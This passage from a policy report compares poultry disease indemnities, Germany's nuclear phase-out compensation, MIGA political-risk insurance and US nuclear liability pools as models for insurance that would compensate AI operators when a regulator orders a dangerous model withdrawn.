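When a dangerous contagious disease reaches a farm, many governments order the whole herd or flock killed and pay the owner for the animals. The US government has routinely compensated poultry farmers since the current bird flu outbreak began in 2022, whereas Boeing's grounding insurance paid once, for a small part of the loss. The government pays partly to secure farmers' cooperation, because they are usually the first to know that their animals are sick. This is the closest working example of what withdrawal insurance is supposed to do, although it covers the animals and not the income a farm loses while it stands empty.

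### From a sick bird to a payment

Highly pathogenic avian influenza, the severe form of bird flu, kills nearly every bird that catches it. The US responds by "stamping out", which means killing the whole infected flock and, where necessary, other flocks exposed to the virus. *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (Antognoli, 2026) reports that the outbreak had affected 212 million birds and 1,005 commercial flocks by April 2026.

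The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), runs the compensation programme. In its guidance for farmers, APHIS describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. The farmer reports sick birds.
2. Once officials have identified the virus, they and the farmer draw up an inventory of every living bird and of the eggs on hand.
3. APHIS multiplies these numbers by standard values for each type of bird and egg, which it updates every year from market data.
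4. Workers kill the flock under federal and state supervision.
5. The farmer signs the paperwork and receives the money in about two to three weeks.

A farmer who thinks the standard values are too low has 15 days to appeal and must support the appeal with an independent appraisal. If the appeal succeeds, APHIS pays the extra amount later, so a dispute about money doesn't have to delay the slaughter. The same arrangement would be useful in a withdrawal policy.

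*Claims not allowed*, a section of the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bars compensation claims from owners who broke quarantine or moved animals in violation of disease-control rules.

Many poultry farmers raise birds that belong to a larger company, and these contract growers can receive part of the payment. Under eCFR's *Highly pathogenic avian influenza; conditions for payment*, the grower's share is the daily value of the contract multiplied by the days worked. If a grower has a 60-day contract worth $60,000 and officials kill the birds on day 45, the grower gets $45,000 minus anything the owner has already paid. The owner gets the rest of the flock's value. Growers therefore have a reason to cooperate even though they don't own the birds.

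APHIS pays separately for disposing of the birds, replacing contaminated feed and cleaning the barns. It does not pay for lost sales, which can be large. New hens may take up to 20 weeks to start laying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present* (2025). This unpaid loss works like a deductible. Withdrawal insurance, by contrast, would mainly cover lost income.

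### Why APHIS pays only for live birds

APHIS pays nothing for birds that have died of the disease, so a farmer loses money by waiting to report it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a farm has 100,000 hens with a standard value of $10 each, and the total number of deaths doubles every day. If officials complete the inventory when 1,000 hens have died, the farmer receives $990,000. If they complete it five days later, 32,000 hens have died and the farmer receives $680,000.

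The delay costs the farmer $310,000, and nobody has to prove that the farmer knew about the disease and kept quiet. A penalty for late reporting would normally require that proof. But a farmer who reports at once also loses money if officials are slow to arrive.

A count of dead birds can help show that a farmer reported disease late, but an AI fault leaves no comparable evidence. To reduce a payment because an operator delayed reporting a fault, an insurer would need records of when the operator's staff first found it, and the operator would control most of those records.

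Farmers also have little to gain by hiding bird flu. The Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), which contains the current payment rule and APHIS's reasons for it, points out that infected birds would have minimal salvage value at most, because they would probably have died anyway. A farmer who hides the disease is therefore likely to lose both the birds and the payment. Publishing the payment values in advance should also encourage early reporting, which APHIS gives as one reason for doing so.

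### Why one payment cannot do two jobs

Compensation encourages farmers to report an infection but weakens their reason to prevent it, just as withdrawal insurance weakens the insured developer's reason to take care. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, modelled a farmer who decides how much to spend on biosecurity (precautions that keep disease out) before an outbreak and whether to report sick animals after one begins. The government cannot observe the spending or the sickness.

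In the model, a farm earns *π* before the cost of biosecurity. Its biosecurity effort is *b*, at a cost of *w* per unit. An outbreak destroys animals worth *λ* and causes business interruption losses of *χ*, and the government pays *τ*. The farmer's wealth is then:

Healthy: *π* − *wb*

Infected and reported: *π* − *λ* − *χ* + *τ*

If the government pays for everything, so that *τ* = *λ* + *χ*, the infected farm ends up with *π*. The healthy farm ends up with less because it is still paying for biosecurity. A fully compensated farmer would therefore have no financial reason to spend on prevention.

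Cutting the payment gives farmers back a reason to take care, but it also makes hiding an outbreak more attractive. In the model, a farmer who doesn't report can dispose of the animals privately for a salvage value *σ*, unless government surveillance finds the infection first, with probability *q*. Gramig and colleagues propose using two instruments. The compensation leaves enough of the loss with the farmer to encourage care, and a separate fine, *f*, punishes farmers caught hiding an infection.

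A simplified version of the model, constructed here for illustration, shows how large the fine must be. It ignores the farmer's dislike of risk and the chance of later outbreaks. The farmer reports if

*τ* ≥ *q*(*τ* − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*σ*

which means that the fine must be at least (1 − *q*)(*σ* − *τ*)/*q*. Suppose the farmer could get $1 million for the animals by hiding the disease and $600,000 by reporting it. If surveillance finds half of all hidden infections, a fine of $400,000 is enough. If it finds a quarter, the fine has to be $1.2 million. No fine is necessary when the compensation exceeds the salvage value, as it usually does with bird flu.

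An AI operator has much more to gain from hiding a fault. The hypothetical operator would lose $300 million from a withdrawal and receive $243 million from its insurer. If it had a 10% chance of being caught hiding the fault, the penalty would have to be at least $513 million to deter it. Refusing to pay the claim would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 19%. So a withdrawal policy that relied on the threat of losing cover would also need inspectors who were fairly good at finding hidden faults.

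US compensation rises with the number of animals killed. Gramig and colleagues also find from their model that when the government cannot observe farmers' precautions, the payment should fall over at least part of the range as a larger share of the herd becomes infected. This is because a widespread infection suggests that the farmer took few precautions. They warn that the US approach could give farmers a reason to let animals become infected, which could happen if market prices dropped well below the standard values. Similarly, an operator with a failing AI model might welcome its withdrawal.

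They make an exception for extremely contagious diseases, including severe bird flu, which can spread through a careful farm as easily as a careless one. For these diseases, the extent of the infection is weak evidence of how much care a farmer took, so the government needs another way to judge care. If it could observe care directly, it could refuse to pay farmers who had taken too little.

The analysis is theoretical and considers a single farmer, so it cannot show how strongly real farmers respond to either instrument. But it explains why the US government began inspecting barns after relying on compensation alone.

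### From written plans to inspections

In the avian influenza outbreak of 2014 and 2015, APHIS initially paid farmers in full whether or not they had a biosecurity plan. Indemnities came to $200 million, according to the Federal Register. From 2016, larger farms had to declare that they had a plan and were following it to qualify for payment. From 2018, a state agency also had to audit the plan at least once every two years.

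These audits checked documents, and no farm failed them. Farms with approved plans still caught the virus, and investigators found lapses in their precautions. By November 2024, 67 commercial sites had been infected at least twice in the current outbreak, 19 of them three times or more. APHIS had paid these sites about $227 million in indemnities, an average of roughly $3.4 million each. One producer had avoided the required audits, and six of its sites in the same area became infected.

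The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service concluded that farmers might neglect biosecurity because they expected compensation regardless. On 31 December 2024 it began requiring an on-site inspection for some payments. The conditions depend on whether a farm has been infected before and where it is. Officials draw a control area around each infected farm, made up of an infected zone and a surrounding buffer zone, which usually lies three to ten kilometres from the farm.

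| Farm | Condition for compensation if new birds become infected |
|---|---|
| Previously infected in the same outbreak | Pass an inspection, normally in person, before restocking, then a video inspection every six months until the state is free of the disease |
| In a buffer zone | Pass an inspection, normally by video, before the birds arrive, unless the farm passed one in the past six months |
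| In an infected zone | No compensation if the birds become infected within 14 days after officials lift the control area |

Inspectors check things that a written plan can't prove, such as whether rodents have reached the feed. In-person visits are meant to catch what a phone camera would miss. In one of APHIS's examples, an inspector hears moving air and realises the barn has a hole.

The inspections exempt smaller farms, including those that keep fewer than 75,000 egg-laying hens or raise fewer than 100,000 meat chickens a year. But more than 97% of turkeys and 99% of meat chickens live on farms above the size limits.

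A state employee usually carries out the inspection, and an APHIS employee makes the final decision. A farmer whose farm fails has 14 days to ask the programme's manager to reconsider. If the manager agrees that the farm should fail, the case goes to a three-person panel that includes the manager. The agency that would pay the compensation therefore has a large say in whether the farmer qualifies. An AI operator with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would probably insist on a more independent appeal.

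The conditions were still in force in June 2026, when the eCFR showed no amendment since the interim rule of December 2024. That rule took effect before the public could comment. APHIS (2025) reopened it for comments until 14 April 2025 and promised to publish its responses with any changes. According to Antognoli, the government's plan in April 2026 included expanded audits and "streamlined indemnity".

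The government now also pays for prevention directly. In February 2025, USDA announced $500 million for biosecurity and $400 million in relief for affected farmers, in addition to the usual indemnities (USDA 2025). APHIS offers free, voluntary biosecurity assessments to commercial farms that the virus has not reached. Legis1, a political news service, reports that USDA carried out 4,324 biosecurity assessments between January 2025 and July 2026. A farmer has less to lose from an honest inspection if the government helps pay for repairs.

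The failure of the paper audits is the most useful part of this history for withdrawal insurance. Easily checked conditions reduce arguments over claims, but if every operator can meet them by filing a document, they will not separate careful operators from careless ones, and someone would have to test the model to do that.

### Did the conditions change behaviour?

APHIS had some evidence for inspections when it wrote the rule, because some farms had already volunteered for them. Fewer than 3% of the inspected buffer-zone farms that then brought in birds became infected within 180 days, and none of the previously infected farms that had volunteered did.

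These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. Farmers who volunteer for an inspection are probably more careful than average, and the rule gives no infection rate for similar farms that were not inspected. APHIS acknowledged that the data were limited for this reason.

The repeated infections also do not clearly show carelessness. Wild birds were the main source of infection in poultry, and Antognoli's risk factors for egg farms include nearby waterfowl and a location inside an existing control area. A farm beside a wetland could be infected three times despite good precautions. Other risk factors, such as workers moving between barns, are easier for a farmer to change.

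The outbreak slowed a little after the rule took effect, but this is very weak evidence about the rule's effect. The outbreak had affected about 168.6 million birds by late April 2025, an average of 4.4 million a month, and it affected about 3.8 million a month over the following year. The number of cases varies widely from month to month, apparently with the migration of wild birds, and the government was also spending more on prevention during that time.

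APHIS forecast that the new conditions would save federal and state governments between $39.6 million and $88.7 million and cost producers less than $0.8 million. APHIS assumed that the inspections prevent infections, so the forecast isn't evidence that they do. Farm Forward, a group that campaigns against factory farming, calls the government's audits meaningless and argues that compensation rewards repeat offenders. The record of the paper audits supports the complaint about audits, and the share of farms that fail the new inspections would help show whether that complaint still applies.

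It is even harder to measure whether compensation makes farmers report sooner. Official figures leave out outbreaks that farmers successfully hide. A better test would compare how many birds had died by the time similar farms reported outbreaks before and after the payment rules changed.

### Taxpayers and levy funds

US taxpayers fund the indemnities. The Congressional Research Service reports that APHIS committed $1.811 billion to the bird flu outbreak between February 2022 and February 2025, including $1.195 billion for indemnities, or about $7 in indemnities for each bird affected. As Gramig and colleagues point out, the programme works like insurance without premiums, so a risky farm pays no more than a safe one.

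APHIS both directs the slaughter and pays for it, so it has the same conflict of interest that a treaty authority would face. But when an outbreak costs more than APHIS has budgeted, the agriculture secretary can transfer money from the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body that can borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury. APHIS therefore doesn't have to cut its other work to pay for a large cull. A treaty authority with a small fixed fund would be under more pressure to leave a dangerous model in service.

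Germany and the Netherlands make farmers share the cost. In most German states, livestock keepers must pay a yearly contribution for each animal into an animal disease fund, or *Tierseuchenkasse*. The rate depends on the species and the state, and a fund can raise it after an expensive outbreak. The fund and the state government usually each pay half of the compensation. Under the federal Animal Health Act, keepers can lose their claim if, through their own fault, they fail to report a disease promptly, break disease-control rules, understate the number of their animals or don't pay their contributions. The authorities can still pay part of the claim when the fault is minor.

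Dutch keepers pay levies into a national Animal Health Fund at rates that differ by type of animal. The government and the farming sectors agree on a cap on each sector's contributions over several years, and the government pays any costs above it. For AI, this would resemble a pool owned by all the operators, with the treaty authority as insurer of last resort.

Under a flat levy per animal, careful and careless farmers pay the same amount. The levy raises money and keeps low-risk farmers in the pool, but payment rules have to provide the incentive for care and honesty. Gramig and colleagues, citing a 1999 study, report that after outbreaks of classical swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease, the Netherlands and Belgium stopped paying for dead animals and paid only part of the value of diseased ones, to encourage early reporting. Under such rules, a farmer who reports while most of the herd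 is healthy receives much more than one who waits.

### Where the comparison fails

APHIS can pay within weeks because hens have a market price, so it only has to count the birds and look up their value, not estimate what the farm would have earned. An AI model rarely has a market price, and its value lies mostly in future income. A daily payment agreed in advance could make withdrawal claims almost as quick to settle, but someone would have to negotiate the figure for each model.

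Poultry farms are also numerous. Over four years APHIS dealt with about 1,000 infected commercial flocks, enough to learn that its audits were failing and change them. A treaty authority would see far fewer withdrawals, so it would learn much more slowly. Each operator would also have far more influence over the authority's decisions than one farmer has over APHIS.

Farmers as a group have influence, and so do their customers. Egg prices reached a record $6.23 a dozen in March 2025, and the government's plan to lower them included looking for ways to kill fewer laying hens. A bill in Congress would extend compensation to every poultry producer in a control area, including those who never had an infected bird. Compensating the owners of slaughtered flocks evidently doesn't satisfy everyone the orders affect. Businesses that depend on a withdrawn AI model could press for its return in the same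 way.

The most important difference between the owner of an infected flock and the owner of a dangerous AI model is what each gives up by obeying. An infected flock will soon be dead and worthless, so even modest compensation is better than keeping it. A dangerous AI model can keep earning $50 million a month while it stays in service. The closer parallel is a healthy flock that officials kill because it was exposed to the virus, since its owner gives up birds that might have survived and kept laying, and so has a real reason to object.

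Even that owner can usually recover more easily than an AI operator. One farm's eggs are much like another's, so a farmer who restocks can sell at the market price, which may have risen because of the outbreak. An operator whose customers have moved to a rival has to win them back. Livestock compensation has never had to cover that kind of loss, so its apparent success with farmers is limited evidence that withdrawal insurance would win over a leading AI company.

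## Germany's nuclear exit and insurance against government action

US poultry farmers know the payment rules before an outbreak begins, but the owners of Germany's nuclear reactors had no such rules when parliament ordered the reactors to close in 2011. They reached a final settlement only in 2021. Companies that invest abroad can buy insurance against some government actions of this kind from the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), a treaty body. But MIGA excludes losses from ordinary safety regulation, which withdrawal insurance would have to cover.

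### How Germany closed its reactors

Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power. In 2001 the government and the energy companies agreed how much more electricity each reactor could produce before it had to close, and parliament wrote these allowances into law in 2002. The law set no closing dates, and a company could transfer an older reactor's allowance to a newer one.

In late 2010, under a new government, parliament granted extra allowances, enough to run each reactor for about 12 more years on average. According to *Die Schlussrechnung*, an article in a German economics journal, a contract divided the expected earnings equally between the companies and the state.

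Three months later, a tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's eight oldest reactors to shut down for three months. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) reports that the shutdown went ahead without independent regulatory advice on the plants' safety. That summer parliament cancelled the extension and set a closing date for every reactor, with the last to close at the end of 2022.

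Fukushima had revealed no new danger in the German reactors. Germany's highest court later accepted this but held that parliament could still respond to the public's changed view of the risk. A treaty authority could face the same situation if an AI accident in one country turned people against similar models elsewhere.

### What the Constitutional Court ruled

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) summarises the judgment of 6 December 2016, which upheld most of the law. The court held that the closures were not an expropriation, which requires compensation under German law, because the state had stopped the owners from using their reactors without acquiring anything itself. It also held that a licence to run a reactor was not property. By this reasoning, an order to switch off an AI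 model would not be an expropriation, though an order to hand over the chips it runs on might come closer.

The reactors themselves were property, however, and the court found that parliament had to make up for losses of two kinds:

- **Unused allowances from 2002.** RWE and Vattenfall could not use all of theirs before the new closing dates. The companies had received these allowances in return for accepting the original phase-out, so they were entitled to rely on them. E.ON and EnBW had enough reactor capacity left to use theirs, as the Bundesrat (2021), the upper house of parliament, explains in a later bill.
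- **Wasted investments.** Some companies had spent money on their reactors between October 2010 and March 2011 because parliament had just extended the reactors' lives.

The companies received no compensation for the cancelled extension itself, although it would have added about 12 years of output per reactor. The court reasoned that the extension was a recent political decision, not something granted in return for what the companies had done or given up, and that they had not had time to adapt to it.

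A government that promises operators several years of undisturbed use may owe them money if it breaks the promise. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by stating in every hardware licence from the start that the authority can withdraw a model at any time, since operators would then have less to rely on.

### The failed law of 2018 and Vattenfall's arbitration

The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament passed a new law offering up to €1 billion in compensation, but the companies would not have learned the exact amount until 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. To qualify, a company first had to try to sell its unused allowances to competitors on "adequate" terms.

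Vattenfall sued again and won. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains that the new law had never taken effect. That required the European Commission either to approve the law or to confirm in a binding way that it needed no approval, and the German government had only an informal letter. The terms were also unreasonable, because a company couldn't know what price it had to accept and so risked either selling too cheaply or losing its compensation.

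A withdrawal policy could easily contain the same mistake. Insurers usually expect a customer to limit its loss, which for an AI operator might mean moving clients to an older model or renting out idle chips. Unless the policy states which offers the operator must accept, the insurer can argue later that the operator should have taken a worse one.

Vattenfall also took Germany to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) in Washington, where foreign investors can bring claims against governments. The company belongs to the Swedish state, so it was unclear whether it could rely on rights in the German constitution, as DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute* explains. The Constitutional Court made an exception and allowed this, but the arbitration continued until the settlement.

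### Who received what

In March 2021, the government and the companies agreed on compensation of €2.43 billion. The payments in the table come from the environment ministry's summary of the deal, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. The earlier claims come from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, and the figure for RWE's claim is an analysts' estimate.

| Company | Claim in 2016 (€ million) | Paid for lost electricity (€ million) | Paid for wasted investments (€ million) | Total paid (€ million) |
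|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 4,700 | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
| RWE | 6,000 | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | – | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 8,000 | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

In total, the companies received about 13% of the €19 billion the industry had been talking about. E.ON received about 0.5% of its claim. In a statement republished in FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*, it said it had invested "several hundred million euros" because of the extension, so it probably recovered only a small part of that investment.

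The government valued the lost electricity at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. RWE could not produce 25.9 million megawatt-hours of its allowance, worth €860 million at that rate. E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, PreussenElektra, wanted to buy 13 million megawatt-hours of Vattenfall's allowance for use in other reactors. PreussenElektra refused to pay more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour and Vattenfall refused to accept less, so that became the price. The government paid Vattenfall the remaining €19.30 per megawatt-hour, and Vattenfall received another €181 million from PreussenElektra.

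In return, the companies dropped all their cases, including the arbitration, and gave up the right to bring new ones. S&P Global reports that Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, called the deal "acceptable" and welcomed the end of "many years of costly and time-consuming disputes".

### Did the prospect of payment reduce resistance?

By 2016 the companies were fighting over money, and WISE International notes that they did not ask the court to let them run the reactors for longer. RWE said the ruling would not affect the nuclear exit, according to Clean Energy Wire (2016). The closing dates stayed in force throughout the dispute, and the 2021 settlement did not change them. For a safety regulator, this is much better than a dispute in which the dangerous product stays in use.

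The German case is weak evidence that compensation made the companies accept closure. Nobody had promised them any in 2011, and they had little hope of reversing a decision that parliament had made by law. Polls also regularly found that about 70% of Germans rejected nuclear power. An AI operator that only has to change one regulator's mind has a better chance of reversing a decision. Germany did extend the operation of its last three reactors until April 2023, but because of an energy crisis, not a company's lawsuit.

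The prospect of payment may well have moved the companies' resistance into the courts. With billions at stake, they had good reason to keep suing, and Vattenfall did so and won in 2020. The contract that ended the dispute, the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), records that the companies were also in litigation with each other over the allowances.

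Payment after ten years would do little to stop an AI operator from lobbying. Suppose the operator expects to recover $243 million of its $300 million loss, but only after a decade. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, the payment is worth $94 million today, which leaves $206 million at stake. In the earlier lobbying model, the operator would spend $28 million to prevent the withdrawal, compared with less than $3 million if the insurer paid at once. A policy that fixes the amount and payment date in advance would avoid most of this problem.

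### How political risk insurance works

Political risk insurance protects companies that invest abroad, and their lenders, against harmful acts by governments. Private insurers, national export credit agencies and international bodies sell it, and MIGA (2024) describes itself as the largest of the international bodies. Policies generally cover expropriation, broken government contracts, war and civil disturbance, and rules that stop investors from taking money out of a country.

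Expropriation cover can pay even if the investor keeps its property. Suppose a foreign company builds a power station and the government cancels the station's operating licence to give the market to a local rival. The company still owns the building but can't earn anything from it. MIGA (2017) includes such cases when it describes the cover as protection against a government that nationalises a project or makes it impossible to operate "through discriminatory measures".

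MIGA is part of the World Bank Group. Its founding treaty, the *Convention Establishing the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency* (1985), took effect in 1988 and allows it to insure investments in developing member countries, particularly against risks that private insurers won't cover on reasonable terms. MIGA is therefore a precedent for a treaty authority that acts as an insurer, although it insures against governments' misconduct and not against their safety decisions.

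MIGA's *Condensed Quarterly Financial Statements* (2026) show that in March 2026 member states had subscribed $1.92 billion in capital but had paid in only $366 million. MIGA can demand the other $1.55 billion if it needs the money to meet its obligations.

By September 2026 MIGA was insuring $42.9 billion of investments, according to its *Financial Results*. It had passed about 70% of this to reinsurers and held $2.2 billion of equity to support the remaining $12.3 billion of risk. The World Bank's *A Major Guarantee Milestone* explains that private insurers take part of the risk for part of the premium, which has also helped the private market to grow. A treaty authority could share the risk of withdrawal insurance in the same way, but only if private insurers were willing to take it.

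An insurer with MIGA's equity could pay nine withdrawal claims of $243 million each. If it also collected all the unpaid capital, it could pay 15, still fewer than the 20 operators in the earlier example. It would be far too small to insure Anthropic, whose six-month sales of almost $34 billion are about 15 times MIGA's equity.

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) can safely insure more than its capital because its projects are spread over many countries, which are unlikely to seize them all in the same year. Its treaty sets an initial ceiling of 150% of its subscribed capital and reserves, plus part of its reinsurance. Member states can raise the 150% to at most 500%. A fund for 20 AI operators under one regulator would need a much lower ceiling, since a single fault could lead to claims from all of them.

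MIGA also leaves part of every loss with the investor. Its *Operational Regulations* (2011) normally limit payment to 90% of a loss. The investor must keep at least 5% of the risk uninsured, or 1% for loans.

**Pricing.** MIGA sets a yearly premium for each type of risk according to the project and the country. It can't raise the rate during the first five years of a contract. After that, it can raise rates only for a whole group, such as an economic sector or a set of countries, and the increases can't total more than 100% of the original rate. A claim alone therefore doesn't raise an investor's premium during the contract. Withdrawal insurance could copy this rule to avoid the extra lobbying that experience rating encourages.

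MIGA's net premium income was $150 million in the year to June 2026, or about 1.3% of its average net exposure. At that rate, $243 million of cover would cost roughly $3 million a year. A withdrawal insurer would expect to pay out $4.9 million a year on the same cover if the annual risk of an order were 2%, so MIGA's prices are a poor guide to the scheme's cost.

MIGA usually treats an expropriation as a total loss only after the project has stopped, or the investor has lost a basic right over it, for 365 days in a row, though a contract can set a different period. Once the investor has supplied all the evidence, MIGA normally has 60 to 365 days to decide. The one-year test makes sense for seized factories, but it would rule out any payment for the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models or for a six-month withdrawal.

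### Recovering the money from governments

MIGA has paid very few claims. It reports on its undated page *Dispute Resolution* that it resolved all but two of the disputes that would otherwise have led to claims, and that it paid eight more claims after war or civil disturbance. MIGA raised its reserves for specific claims from $6 million to $50 million between June 2025 and March 2026, so more payments may follow.

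One reason for this record is that MIGA can recover what it pays out. The host government must approve the cover before MIGA insures an investment. If MIGA pays for an expropriation, it takes over the investor's legal claim against that government, and all member states must recognise its right to do so. A government that seizes an insured project therefore faces a claim from a World Bank body instead of a single foreign company. MIGA also mediates disputes before they become claims. It calls the effect an "umbrella of deterrence" against government actions that would disrupt insured investments.

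Withdrawal insurance needs nearly the opposite effect from MIGA's cover, because a safety regulator must be able to order a withdrawal without fearing a bill from the insurer. If MIGA's rules applied to AI models, a government that ordered the withdrawal of a dangerous model might have to repay the operator's insurer, so it might wait for more evidence while people were at risk.

MIGA's rules also require an investor to use the legal remedies available in the host country and to pursue its rights as diligently as if it had no insurance. MIGA can delay or refuse payment if the investor doesn't pursue a remedy as instructed.

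A withdrawal insurance policy with the same clause would require the operator to contest the order. The policy should instead pay an operator that complies, whether or not the operator appeals.

### Why MIGA excludes ordinary safety rules

Article 11 of MIGA's treaty excludes from cover "non-discriminatory measures of general application which governments normally take" to regulate economic activity. MIGA's regulations list taxes, price controls, environmental and labour laws, and public safety measures as examples. MIGA can still cover a measure that discriminates against the investor, or one designed to make the investor abandon the project or sell it cheaply. It can also cover a series of measures that together amount to expropriation, even if each looks ordinary alone.

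The German closures would almost certainly fall under this exclusion, even if MIGA insured investments in rich countries. They applied to every reactor, and parliament aimed to protect life and health. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is harder to classify, because it named one company and the government published no reasons. An order against one faulty model would probably count as ordinary regulation if the regulator applied the same safety standard to everyone.

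The treaty doesn't explain the exclusion, but several reasons are likely. A new safety rule can affect every company in an industry at once, so the insurer could face many claims at the same time. Cover could also create moral hazard, because a factory owner could neglect repairs and then claim when inspectors closed the site. MIGA has a separate exclusion for government actions that result from the investor's own illegal conduct. Finally, few governments would approve insurance that let MIGA pursue them for enforcing a fire code, and if no government were at fault, MIGA would have nobody to recover the money from.

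Withdrawal insurance would have to cover the non-discriminatory orders that MIGA excludes. If it paid only for discriminatory orders, it would protect operators that a government had treated unfairly and leave those with dangerous models uninsured. With the full $300 million still at stake, the uninsured operators would have reason to fight withdrawal in the cases where compliance matters most.

This makes the insurance much more expensive to run. MIGA reports ten paid claims since 1988, although it now backs dozens of new projects a year. An insurer covering only 20 operators, each with a 2% yearly risk of withdrawal, should expect ten claims in 25 years. It could recover money from a government only if a court found an order unlawful, so premiums would have to cover almost all other payouts.

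### Would the scheme turn regulation into a purchase?

Governments normally enforce safety rules without paying the companies that break them. A restaurant with rats in its kitchen has to close at its own expense. If AI operators received money whenever a regulator stopped a dangerous model, the public could seem to be paying for safety it was already entitled to. Operators might come to see any order without compensation as unfair, and other industries could demand the same terms. A regulator with a limited fund might also order only the withdrawals it could afford.

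The German court's reasoning supports part of this objection. The court held that owners of a high-risk technology must accept wide limits on how they use it, and it allowed parliament to cancel 12 years of expected production without paying for it. The companies received compensation because of the state's earlier promises to them, not because they had a general right to payment when a safety law closed their plants.

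Supporters of withdrawal insurance can reply that operators would fund the payments themselves through yearly premiums, with riskier operators paying more. The money would go to any operator that had to withdraw a model. In this respect the scheme would be less like a purchase than the German settlement was, because German taxpayers paid €2.4 billion to companies that had never paid a premium for such cover.

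A treaty could also make a withdrawal order binding even if the insurer delayed or refused to pay. Germany's Constitutional Court did something similar when it left the nuclear plants' closing dates in force while parliament worked out the compensation. The operator would have a claim under the insurance it had paid for, but no right to keep the model running until the money arrived. This would answer the worry that operators were selling their compliance, although an operator that doubted its insurer would still have a reason to lobby against an order before it was issued.

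The reply about premiums is correct only if premiums cover the whole cost, including the worst years. If one fault led to the withdrawal of all 20 operators' models, claims would equal about 33 years of premiums, even with the 50% loading. The public insurer of last resort would have to provide most of that money. It could recover the money later through a levy on all hardware licence holders, but taxpayers would bear the loss if operators went bankrupt or gave up their licences.

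A subsidy would weaken the reply further. In the lobbying model, winning operators over requires a subsidy of $52 million per case, which would cover about 61% of the insurer's average payout. A scheme funded entirely by operators would largely avoid the charge that the public is buying their compliance, but operators would have good reason to lobby against its adoption.

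## Nuclear liability pools and the AI insurance schemes modelled on them

The US nuclear industry pays for most of its own accident cover, and supporters of withdrawal insurance hope AI operators would pay for most of theirs. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners must buy private insurance and also help pay for serious accidents at one another's plants. Several proposals for AI are based on this scheme, but they cover harm to the public rather than the withdrawal of a model. Because reactor owners share the cost of accidents, they have a reason to want a dangerous plant closed. A pool that covered withdrawals could instead give AI operators a reason to keep a dangerous model in service, since they would all share the cost of withdrawing it.

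### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

In the 1950s utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress limited how much they could owe. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation they also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove who was at fault.

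| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to $15.8 billion per accident |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

A retrospective premium is a payment owners make only after a loss. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if the damage exceeds the first two layers. Suppose an accident causes $3.5 billion of damage. The insurers pay $500 million, and the owners split the other $3 billion equally across their reactors, at about $32 million each. A company with five reactors would owe about $158 million, even if it had a perfect safety record and the accident happened at another company's plant.

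Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the maximum would take almost seven years. The yearly limit protects owners from bankruptcy but could delay payments to victims. A similar delay would defeat the purpose of withdrawal insurance. However, a pool of 20 AI operators could pay a single $243 million claim at once if each contributed about $12 million.

Owners have never had to pay retrospective premiums under the act. The most expensive accident so far was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts claims and legal costs at $71 million, about half of the $140 million then available from private insurers. The insurers advanced living expenses to families who evacuated, long before the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

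If damage exceeds the limit, Congress must consider further relief, but the act names no source for the money. The Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the US limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be about $48 billion. An AI operator deciding whether to obey an order would need a firmer promise than this from an insurer of last resort.

### Why reactor owners inspect one another

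Because every owner may have to pay for an accident at the worst-run plant, each has a financial reason to check on the others. The industry does this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

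Retrospective premiums are probably only part of the reason self-regulation worked in the nuclear industry. Three Mile Island cost other plant owners nothing in retrospective premiums, but it damaged public trust in all of them and made stricter regulation more likely. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* lists both pressures, along with peer pressure and shared insurance, among the conditions that made self-regulation work.

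The link between money and inspections is clearer at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. NEIL insures the plants themselves, and its members must join INPO. When losses exceed its funds, it can charge members up to ten times their annual premium, according to a credit rating report on Business Wire. Entergy's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of the utility's annual report for 2025, notes that NEIL has used this power. NEIL can also change a plant's deductible and limits after its own inspections, so a badly run plant may get worse cover before it suffers a loss.

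### Does outage insurance cover a regulator's order?

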